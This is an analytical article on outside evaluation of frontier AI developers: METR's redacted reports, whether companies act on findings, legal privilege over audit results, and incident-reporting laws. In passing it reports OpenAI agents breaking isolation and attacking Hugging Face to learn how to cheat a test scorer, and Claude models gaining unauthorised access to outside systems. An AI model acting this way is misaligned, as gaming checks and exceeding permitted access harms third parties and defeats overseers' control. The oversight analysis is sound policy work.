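The checklist is a set of assumptions that METR asks a developer to confirm, such as that nobody has trained the model in a way that would conceal a dangerous ability. Anthropic completed it in 2025, and METR published the questions without the answers. To check for misrepresentation, Anthropic let METR interview employees who had not seen the answers, but METR had done only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, and because the answers are unpublished, former employees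 who might recognize a false one can't point it out.

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. This was a sensible compromise, because readers still learned roughly what the agents had been thinking and could see which words were METR's. But anyone who doubts METR's account of an agent's motives would want the original wording, since small differences in phrasing can change whether a model seems to have been scheming or confused.

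### Limits set before the work began

In July 2026, during a hacking test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

OpenAI invited two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI asked them back twice, once to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data and once to provide a fuller set of transcripts after they complained of gaps. METR thought the extra data greatly strengthened the report.

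The parties had agreed that the investigators would examine only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and OpenAI set the relevant dates as 26 June to 13 July. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The investigators were also not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI wrote a separate report that drew partly on their work, but they did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check it.

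So the three investigators could explain what the agents had done, but had much less to say about what the company had done, which a regulator or an insurer would probably care about more. OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could publicly describe the scope and terms, so readers at least knew about these gaps. If the terms had been confidential, readers might have mistaken the report for a full inquiry.

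Anthropic agreed to a broader investigation by METR in September 2026, after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said METR could read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who would be free to share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks but could be extended, and Anthropic intended to allow as much time as METR thought necessary. Anthropic had already found the fourth incident while assembling material for METR, in a set of transcripts it had missed in its first search.

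METR does not seem to have published its report on these incidents. Its front page featured no such report on 5 December 2026. The list of publications in METR's *Updates* had none by 23 November, though that list omits some research, including the Hugging Face report. If the original eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they should have ended in November. An extension could innocently explain the delay, and nothing suggests that Anthropic has blocked the report.

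### What METR held back

METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and describes this as its standard policy. It does accept free use of the models, and estimated that it had used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's credits on that investigation. These credits can pay for experiments but not salaries. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million from other sources in six months, so it depends on developers mostly for access.

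That dependence has affected what METR writes. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR disclosed that it had been fairly reluctant to contest redactions, had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". Any careful author would drop such claims. Avoiding comparisons is harder to justify, because customers choosing between two developers, and officials deciding which one to inspect first, want to know which is worse.

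METR also disclosed that it had worried a harsh account in the Hugging Face report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry influenced its judgement calls on drafting and redaction. It said it also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In both cases METR stood by its substantive conclusions.

One reader commented on the *Frontier Risk Report* that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That is a roughly accurate description of voluntary testing. METR's defence is that the alternative to a tactful report may be no report. This is also plausible, but it means that METR's silence about a company's faults is weaker evidence that there are none than it would be if METR could not lose its access.

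### The redaction summary statement

METR now opens reports of this kind with a redaction summary statement, which briefly explains whether the developer's redactions affected its conclusions. In nearly identical statements in May and August 2026, METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR negotiates for the right to disclose this. For its work at Anthropic in the autumn, it was allowed to reveal whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

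A clean statement means that METR has seen everything the developer removed and believes the published text fairly explains why METR reached its conclusions, or has flagged the places where the text does not. Most readers can't see the unredacted version, so without the statement they would have to guess whether the published text is fair. A developer that wants a clean statement also has a reason to redact less.

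The statement depends on what METR considers important and on the question it set out to answer. In the May pilot, companies removed what METR called "interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims, and METR neither qualified its statement nor marked the gaps. METR acknowledged that this was a subjective call. A reader with a different question, such as how carefully a particular company watches its agents, might have found those details important.

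A clean statement covers only whether a developer removed material that METR wanted to publish. It doesn't cover subjects the parties excluded from the scope, documents the developer never showed METR, claims METR decided not to make, or any company that used a silent exit.

When redactions do matter, METR qualifies the statement. Readers then know that part of the argument is hidden but can't judge how strong that part is. In the hypothetical dispute over a biological weapons finding, for example, readers would learn from a qualified statement that the decisive evidence was missing, but they still couldn't tell whether the evaluator or the developer was right.

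### The missing evidence about Anthropic's research

METR's November 2026 assessment shows how much a developer can remove from an assessment without changing its conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, and they conducted about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

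METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

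METR could publish some of the evidence behind its verdict, including an analysis of benchmark scores. This put the recent rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR could also show how much the estimate depended on analytical choices. Including models from every developer reduced it to 1.4, and other choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. Sceptics can scrutinise these figures, but other evidence persuaded METR more. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

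The redactions disappointed some commentators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, called them unfortunate, though he accepted METR's main estimate as what had "been obviously happening". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complained that the public had received the conclusion without the evidence.

Brinsa's article also contains the best argument for giving evaluators access on these terms. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR, which had read both versions, worked out from figures in the private one that a leading indicator Anthropic relied on pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have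 told readers more than "less than two" did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public would probably not have learned of this difference without an outside evaluator inside the company. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's review, but it left in an embarrassing comparison, which suggests that it was using its redactions mainly for the purpose it gave.

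Anthropic's leaders have called for the whole industry to slow down, so keeping methods that speed up research away from other developers is arguably a safety measure. It also protects Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each aim contributed to the redaction.

A committee of the British House of Commons has since asked for the missing material. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, answered on 4 December that the information was highly commercially sensitive and that the committee could not have the unredacted report or the omitted passages. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that the company continues to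 assess. White did not offer the committee a confidential reading. Fear of helping competitors is a good reason to keep the evidence out of a public report, but a weaker reason to refuse to let a few legislators or their advisers examine it in private.

Anthropic said in October that evaluators would see sensitive information in private and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. In November, the evaluators could publish their conclusions but only a minority of the best evidence.

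That matters less if readers can rely on expert judgement alone. Investors accept a short opinion from a financial auditor without seeing the company's invoices, because auditors follow common standards that others can inspect. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI has not reached that point. She was writing in a personal capacity, a month after investigating the Hugging Face attack for METR. She says that the science of how AI might escape human control is very young, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try. Companies also don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. She therefore considers talk of "auditing" and "verifying" premature, and argues that researchers can't develop proper standards while they have to rely on opaque judgements.

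Her argument is persuasive, and it applies to METR's judgements as much as to Anthropic's. A second evaluator, or a government body such as the UK's AISI, could partly fix this by reading the redacted evidence and saying publicly whether it agrees with METR. Readers would then no longer depend on a single organisation's interpretation, and competitors would learn nothing from the statement.

### Whether developers act on published findings

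Publication is supposed to pressure developers to fix what evaluators find. Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for signs of this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that described what might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

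Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86 per cent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding. The researchers documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, with binding action in only one case.

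The 86 per cent figure could include findings that developers acted on, because a company would count as not having responded if it repaired a safeguard without announcing it, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator. In 2025, METR's private questions led Anthropic to correct its own report, which suggests that evaluators have some influence that the public doesn't see. Companies also have an ordinary reason not to announce a repair, since describing it may help the next attacker.

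People outside a company can't tell whether it has quietly fixed a problem or left it alone, and a developer that did nothing about a published finding would usually face no formal consequence. Belfer Center researchers compared evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI would benefit from similar formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix. The simplest would require a developer to answer each significant finding in writing, even if only to disagree.

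## Can legal privilege keep audit findings secret?

The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report still exists, and a court could order either organisation to produce it. Their confidentiality agreement would not prevent that, because parties can't use such an agreement to refuse a subpoena, which is a legal demand for documents or testimony. At most, a judge might issue a protective order to keep sensitive material from the public.

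Legal privilege can defeat a subpoena. It lets a party withhold certain communications with lawyers, or material prepared for litigation, even if they are relevant to the case. Attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, so if a developer's lawyers hire an evaluator and the privilege covers the evaluator's work, the developer decides whether anyone else may see it.

### When privilege covers an outside expert

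In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company's lawyers had questioned employees around the world about possible bribes. The U.S. Supreme Court held that privilege covered the answers, including those from employees too junior to direct the company's response.

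An outside evaluator is neither the client nor the lawyer, so a developer that wants attorney-client privilege to cover the evaluator's work has to rely on an extension of the privilege. The extension comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Kovel, an accountant at a tax law firm, refused to tell a grand jury about his conversations with a client, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison.

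The appeals court compared an accountant to an interpreter. If a lawyer needs an accountant's help to understand a client's tax affairs, privilege can cover what the client tells the accountant. Privilege doesn't apply if the client wants only accounting work, or wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's. The court set the sentence aside and sent the case back because nobody had established why the client was talking to Kovel.

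*Kovel* fits an expert who explains to a lawyer what a developer's engineers already know. Most evaluators run tests to learn things that nobody at the company knows. Their work is closer to the facts of *United States v. Ackert* (1999), from the same court, in which Paramount's tax lawyer contacted an investment banker to learn more about a deal the banker was proposing. The judges assumed that the conversations helped the lawyer advise Paramount, but held that privilege did not cover them because the lawyer was seeking information that Paramount did not have. On that reasoning, new test results would fall outside the privilege even if the developer's lawyers had asked for them. McGuireWoods' *The Critical Kovel Doctrine Started With a Goofy Analogy* (2025) notes that the only consultants within the privilege are usually translators or interpreters. Some courts apply the privilege more broadly.

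Evaluators fit better under the work-product doctrine, which protects documents that a party, its lawyer or its consultant prepares in anticipation of litigation. The protection is weaker, though, because an opponent can get the documents by showing that it has a substantial need for them and cannot obtain equivalent evidence without undue hardship. Even then, the court must protect the lawyers' opinions and legal theories.

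No court had ruled on privilege for AI red teaming when Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke wrote *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, apparently in 2024. The closest precedents concern data breaches. After a breach, companies hire outside technical experts, often through a law firm, to find out what went wrong.

### Capital One and Target

In July 2019, the bank Capital One discovered a data breach. It already had a contract with the security company Mandiant to investigate such incidents. Within days, the bank's outside law firm signed a new agreement for Mandiant to do the same work under the lawyers' direction. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over (*In re Capital One*, 2020).

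Target, a retailer, had more success withholding documents about its own breach five years earlier. One Verizon team investigated the breach on behalf of credit card companies, while Target's lawyers engaged a separate Verizon team to help them give legal advice. The two teams did not discuss the lawyers' investigation with each other. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota read a sample of the disputed documents in private and let Target withhold most of those still in dispute (*In re Target*, 2015).

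| | Capital One | Target's protected investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned the work? | The bank, under a standing contract; its law firm took over direction after the breach | Outside lawyers, with their own engagement letter |
| Who paid? | The bank, from a "business critical" retainer and then its cybersecurity budget, which it later relabelled as legal expenses | The court's order gives no answer |
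| Who received the results? | The law firm, then the board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant | Mainly Target's in-house and outside lawyers |
| Would the company have done the work anyway? | Yes, in much the same form | Probably not, since a separate investigation dealt with the business questions |

The last row mattered most. The Virginia court accepted that Capital One faced a real prospect of lawsuits when Mandiant started work. But the bank also had to show that the report would have been substantially different without that prospect, and it couldn't, because the old and new contracts described the same services. The court treated the report's wide distribution as further evidence that the bank needed it for business and regulatory reasons. It suggested that companies could protect such work by using a different vendor, investigation team or scope of work,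 which is roughly what Target had done.

Target still had to produce its chief executive's updates to the board, because they described the company's business interests and contained no legal advice. The plaintiffs already had the other Verizon team's report and copies of data from Target's systems, so they could learn how the breach happened without the lawyers' documents. A court might be less willing to protect a lawyers' investigation if it were the only investigation.

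Capital One lost its claim of privilege over the Mandiant report, but the plaintiffs received the report under a protective order and it did not become public. A developer that loses a privilege claim may therefore still keep its findings from the public.

### Evaluations before release, and inquiries after an incident

A routine evaluation before a model's release has a weak claim to privilege. Developers commission these tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and would do so even if nobody ever sued them. In a case about Premera, a health insurer, a court refused to protect technology audits done before a breach because they were "normal business functions performed on a regular basis". It made no difference that the insurer had lawyers supervise the audits. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conclude that work-product protection will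 almost never cover security work before a breach, since a company can't reasonably anticipate a lawsuit over a failure that hasn't happened.

Privilege can still cover work done only to help a lawyer give advice. A court protected a consultant's communications with lawyers for the restaurant chain Arby's because the lawyers had hired the consultant solely to help them judge whether Arby's complied with a payment card security standard. Eichen and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for AI, in which one team tests a model's general performance and another, working under outside lawyers, looks for legal problems such as copyright infringement or discrimination. This could work for a narrow legal question, but it would be much harder to argue that a test for biological weapons risk is mainly for legal advice, especially if the developer's own safety policy calls for the test.

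A developer also can't make a bad result privileged by sending it to its lawyers afterward. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in New York in February 2026, an executive created documents with a public AI tool and later shared them with his lawyers. The judge refused to protect them, writing that unprivileged communications "are not somehow alchemically changed into privileged ones" when a client shares them with counsel, as quoted in Kobre & Kim's *User Beware*. In the hypothetical dispute over a biological weapons finding, the evaluator's report would therefore stay unprivileged if the developer forwarded it to its lawyers, though their advice about whether to release the model would be privileged.

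A company has a stronger case for privilege when an inquiry follows an incident, because lawsuits are then a real possibility. OpenAI could hardly have claimed privilege for METR and Redwood's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, since it had invited them to publish and had obvious operational reasons to want to know what its agents had done. But OpenAI's outside lawyers could have hired another team, with separate instructions, to help them prepare for claims by Hugging Face. If that team reported only to the lawyers, the *Target* decision suggests that a court might protect its work.

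Using legal privilege to protect audit findings would reduce safety. A court protected a Mandiant report on a breach at Experian, a credit reporting company, partly because the company had not given the full report to the team responding to the incident. Lawyers who follow that example with AI may keep reports of a model's misbehaviour from the engineers who could correct it. An evaluator working for the lawyers would also have to give up the right to publish, which is one of the main signs outsiders can use to judge whether an evaluator is independent.

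### Reports that nobody writes

Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed lawyers, investigators, insurers and others in 69 sessions from 2020 to 2022 about how seeking privilege changes the response to a cyberattack. None of the 23 lawyers they interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. A lawyer said that about three-quarters of investigations produced a written report before *Capital One*, but that at least three-quarters produced none afterwards.

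Some lawyers also keep recommendations out of writing. If an expert lists nine improvements and the client makes only three, the list could help a plaintiff prove negligence after the next attack. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* quotes one law firm that openly suggested companies consider having no investigative report at all.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't show how common these practices are across the industry. But the interviews do point to a danger that the court decisions don't address, which is that a judge can't order a company to produce a report nobody wrote. If frontier developers copied these practices, a board or a regulator might get a phone call about a dangerous finding instead of a document it could check.

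Schwarcz and colleagues also found that almost all their interviewees thought worries about secrecy had a minimal effect on security work done *before* a breach, even though privilege rarely covers that work. This suggests that developers would keep testing models before release even if privilege didn't cover the tests. The evidence is indirect, however, because frontier developers may fear lawsuits more than ordinary companies do.

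### Facts are not privileged

Privilege protects a communication about a fact, but the fact itself can still come out in discovery, when the parties to a lawsuit demand evidence from each other. The Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn* that a client can refuse to reveal what it told its lawyer, but can't withhold a relevant fact merely because it told the lawyer about it. In that case, the tax authorities were free to question Upjohn's employees themselves, and had already interviewed about 25 of them.

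*Upjohn* does not entitle people to read a lawyer's notes to get the facts inside, though they sometimes think it does. In 2025, a former deputy sheriff in Colorado relied on it to try to get a county lawyer's investigation notes. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) explains that she could ask witnesses what had happened but had no right under *Upjohn* to the lawyer's record of what they had said.

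Privilege doesn't cover underlying facts, such as whether a model can help a novice make a weapon. Eichen and colleagues warn developers that opposing lawyers can question employees about a model's capabilities, even if the employees learned of them only from a privileged report. A plaintiff might also arrange new tests. But people have to know what to ask, and a regulator that has never heard of the weapons tests may not think to ask about them.

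New tests may also be impossible if the developer has deleted the version that the evaluator examined. The original transcripts would then be the only evidence of what that version did, which would help a plaintiff show the substantial need required to overcome work-product protection.

### Sharing a report can waive the protection

A client generally waives attorney-client privilege over a communication by showing it to an outsider, unless the two share a common legal interest, as two defendants working together do. Work-product protection is harder to lose, because a company usually waives it only by giving the material to an adversary or making it likely that an adversary will get it.

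Developers risk waiving privilege whenever they publish test results. Eichen and colleagues warn that even a summary can expose the underlying findings, particularly if the company releases the favourable parts and withholds the rest. Courts do not let a party use privileged material to support its case while claiming privilege over the rest of that material. However, the Second Circuit held in *In re von Bulow* (1987) that a lawyer's book about a case waived privilege only for the conversations it disclosed, because nobody had used the book to gain an advantage in court. A favourable paragraph in a system card might therefore not expose a whole privileged report unless the developer relied on that paragraph to defend itself.

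A company that gives a privileged report to a regulator might still want to withhold it from private plaintiffs. Most federal appeals courts that have considered this arrangement, called selective waiver, have rejected it. In *In re Columbia/HCA Healthcare* (2002), a hospital company had given the Justice Department internal audits of its Medicare billing under a confidentiality agreement. Private plaintiffs then sued for overbilling and asked for the audits, and the Sixth Circuit ordered the company to produce them. The court reasoned that privilege exists to encourage frank conversations with lawyers, not with the government, and that a company should not choose which of its opponents can see the evidence. The Eighth Circuit had accepted selective waiver in 1978, but few courts have followed it.

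These decisions treat plaintiffs fairly but discourage companies from volunteering information to officials. Eichen and colleagues advise that the safest course is to disclose little or nothing from privileged red teaming to regulators or the public. A developer that followed this advice would withhold a weapons finding from the officials best able to act on it.

Developers have a reason to withhold a privileged audit report from a regulator if sharing it would waive the privilege. Legislatures can remove that reason. Congress has allowed banks to give privileged material to their federal supervisors without waiving privilege against anyone else. A 2022 law that requires companies in critical industries to report serious cyberattacks contains a similar protection. An equivalent rule for AI would disadvantage plaintiffs little, since they could not have obtained the privileged report if the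 developer had kept it from the regulator.

### Auditors with public duties

A legally required audit, such as the one in Illinois's new law, has an even weaker claim to privilege than a routine evaluation, because the developer must commission it whether or not anyone threatens to sue. Schwarcz and colleagues argue that technical work does not become privileged just because the law requires it and a lawyer coordinates it. But they note that the Sedona Conference's *Privilege and Protection in Cybersecurity* (2019) suggested that information from a mandatory security audit may be privileged.

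The U.S. Supreme Court decided a similar question about financial auditors in *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984). During a routine tax audit of Amerada Hess, an oil company, the Internal Revenue Service found $7,830 in questionable payments. It began a criminal investigation and demanded files from the company's accountants, Arthur Young, but Amerada told the accountants not to comply. The files included their analysis of which tax positions the government might successfully challenge. An appeals court created a new protection for these papers, reasoning that companies would otherwise hide information from their auditors.

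The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that part of the decision. It explained that a lawyer's job is to present the client's case as favourably as possible, whereas an independent auditor has a "public watchdog" function and owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and investors. The court was not worried that companies would stop being candid, because an auditor that could not get the information it needed would have to qualify its opinion or refuse to give one, and responsible managers would not risk that.

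This is a good argument for denying privilege to statutory AI auditors, provided that a qualified opinion would hurt the developer. It is weaker for voluntary evaluations. A public company needs audited accounts, but a developer can usually release a model without an evaluator's approval, so it may lose little by telling the evaluator less. An evaluator working under contract also lacks the legal duty to the public that the court relied on.

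The Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide whether to create an auditor's privilege. In 1998 Congress protected accountants' tax advice, though not in criminal matters, according to the *Journal of Accountancy*. That protection covers advice to a client, which is different from an independent audit.

### Should the law create an audit privilege?

Companies have sometimes asked judges to recognise a privilege for "self-critical analysis", which would protect honest internal reviews whether or not a lawyer took part. The idea began in 1970, when a federal court in Washington protected a hospital's staff reviews of patient care. Most courts have since rejected the privilege or kept it very narrow. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured sailor asked for the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the privilege did not protect routine safety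 reviews conducted before an accident, partly because companies already have good reasons to conduct them, including avoiding lawsuits.

Legislatures have been more sympathetic to audit privilege. Oregon created a privilege for environmental audits in 1993, and more than twenty states later passed laws that offered privilege, immunity from penalties, or both. Supporters argued that a company would look harder for pollution if its own report could not be used as evidence against it. Opponents, including the US Environmental Protection Agency, argued that the laws would hide violations from regulators and neighbours. To limit concealment, many of the laws remove the privilege if a company fails to fix what it finds, and exclude information that the company must report anyway.

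The evidence for the environmental privilege is weak. A 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that these laws had led more facilities to audit themselves. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency if they had recently faced enforcement or had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Neither enforcement nor immunity requires a company to keep its audit secret. A state that wanted AI developers to be more candid could reduce the penalty for problems they report and fix, while leaving the evidence available to others.

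Patient safety law offers a better model. Under a 2005 US act, hospitals can send reports of medical errors to specialist organisations for analysis. The reports and analysis are privileged, but the patient's original medical record is not, so an injured patient can still use it to prove what happened. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 80 per cent of participating hospitals thought the organisations' feedback had helped prevent harm. But this was the hospitals' own opinion, and the survey could not show how much they would have shared without the privilege.

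The law professor Jeff Kosseff and the Sedona Conference have each proposed a cybersecurity privilege that would cover work done both before and after a breach. Schwarcz and colleagues object that protecting the earlier work would hide evidence of whether a company had taken reasonable precautions, while addressing only a minor problem. They would protect only the response to an incident, and in return would require the company to disclose standard information about what happened.

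The same compromise would suit AI. Investigators could write candidly about why an agent escaped its controls and what the developer should change. The developer would still have to disclose what the agent did, which safeguards failed and who was affected. A privilege for routine tests of dangerous capabilities is much harder to defend. Developers already run these tests without that protection, and the results may be the best evidence of what a company knew when it released a model.

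### England and the European Union

When no lawsuit is in prospect, English law gives outside experts less protection than *Kovel* does, because its privilege for legal advice generally excludes a lawyer's communications with third parties. Once litigation is likely, privilege can cover an expert's report if litigation was the dominant reason for writing it. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the widow of a railway worker killed in a collision sought the board's accident report. The board had written it equally to improve safety and to prepare for a claim, so the House of Lords ordered the board to disclose it. A developer's inquiry into an AI incident could easily fail the same test.

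English courts give more protection to companies that share privileged documents with the authorities. In *British Coal Corporation v Dennis Rye (No 2)* (1988), the Court of Appeal held that a company could give privileged documents to the police for a criminal case and still withhold them from its opponent in a civil case. A developer in London could therefore show a privileged report to a regulator, on agreed terms, with less risk of having to give it to others.

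EU law is stricter about which lawyers' communications are privileged. In European Commission competition investigations, privilege covers communications with independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area, if they relate to the client's rights of defence. The EU's highest court confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that it does not cover communications with in-house lawyers. If the same rule applies when the Commission investigates an AI developer, the company could not protect an evaluation by having its own legal department order it.

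## When must a developer report a dangerous finding to the authorities?

Privilege does not excuse a developer from reporting a safety incident to the government, because the facts of the incident are not privileged. But the laws that require such reports mostly cover harm that has already happened. If an evaluator finds in a test that a model could help someone build a weapon, and nobody has been hurt, none of the four main laws requires the developer to report the finding as an incident. Officials may learn of it later from the developer's own broader document on the model's risks.

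California's SB 53 (since January 2026) and the European Union's AI Act already apply. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All four laws put the duty to report on the developer, not the evaluator.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Is the report public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No, but the office publishes anonymised totals from 2027 |
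| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after deciding that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No, but anonymised totals go to state leaders from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | No, but anonymised totals go to state leaders by 2029 |
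| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

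The state laws cover anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that, 10^25. California and Illinois can fine only *large* frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but they face no fine under these laws if they don't.

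The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the start date of January 1, 2028 to developers' safety frameworks and annual audits, but its section on incidents has no such delay. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) is easy to misread on this point because it lists incident reports among several duties after the words "beginning January 1, 2028".

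### What counts as an incident

The copy of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The wording is almost identical in the Illinois law and in New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026):

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or injury
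- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

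If the evaluator in the hypothetical weapons dispute is right, it has found a catastrophic risk, but the risk hasn't materialised, so there is no critical safety incident. Deception is the only trigger that doesn't require harm, and a model that openly helps a novice isn't deceiving its developer. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

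The developer could even deny that there is a catastrophic risk. The state definitions exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. The scientific objection by the developer's staff, that the test measured textbook knowledge, would therefore also be a legal defence.

The exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception is sensible, because a developer might run fewer of these tests if it had to report each one in which a model schemed. But the exclusion may not apply when an evaluator finds the same behaviour in records of ordinary training or internal use, which METR and Apollo are examining at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators are therefore more likely than traditional testers to find something reportable, though a developer could still dispute that the behaviour materially increased catastrophic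 risk.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires harm, so a worrying test result doesn't qualify by itself. The definition covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

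New York originally defined reportable incidents more broadly. The version in Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions* included some events that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", such as the critical failure of a technical control. If an evaluator defeated a model's main safeguard against weapons requests, that might have counted as a reportable incident, but it is doubtful whether a finding about the model's capability alone would have. New York replaced this definition with California's in an amendment signed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The old definition also included any "unauthorized use" of a model that showed increased risk, so a state office could have spent much of its time on minor cases.

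### What officials learn when there is no incident

The state laws also require a large frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must summarize the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". That wording does not clearly require the developer to publish the evaluators' conclusions. In the weapons dispute, the developer might write that outsiders tested the model for biological risks and that, after considering all the evidence, it judged the risk to be acceptable.

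The three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could be fined for falsely claiming that no tester had raised concerns. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt, which protects a developer that has honest scientific grounds for rejecting a result.

Developers can redact these reports only to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

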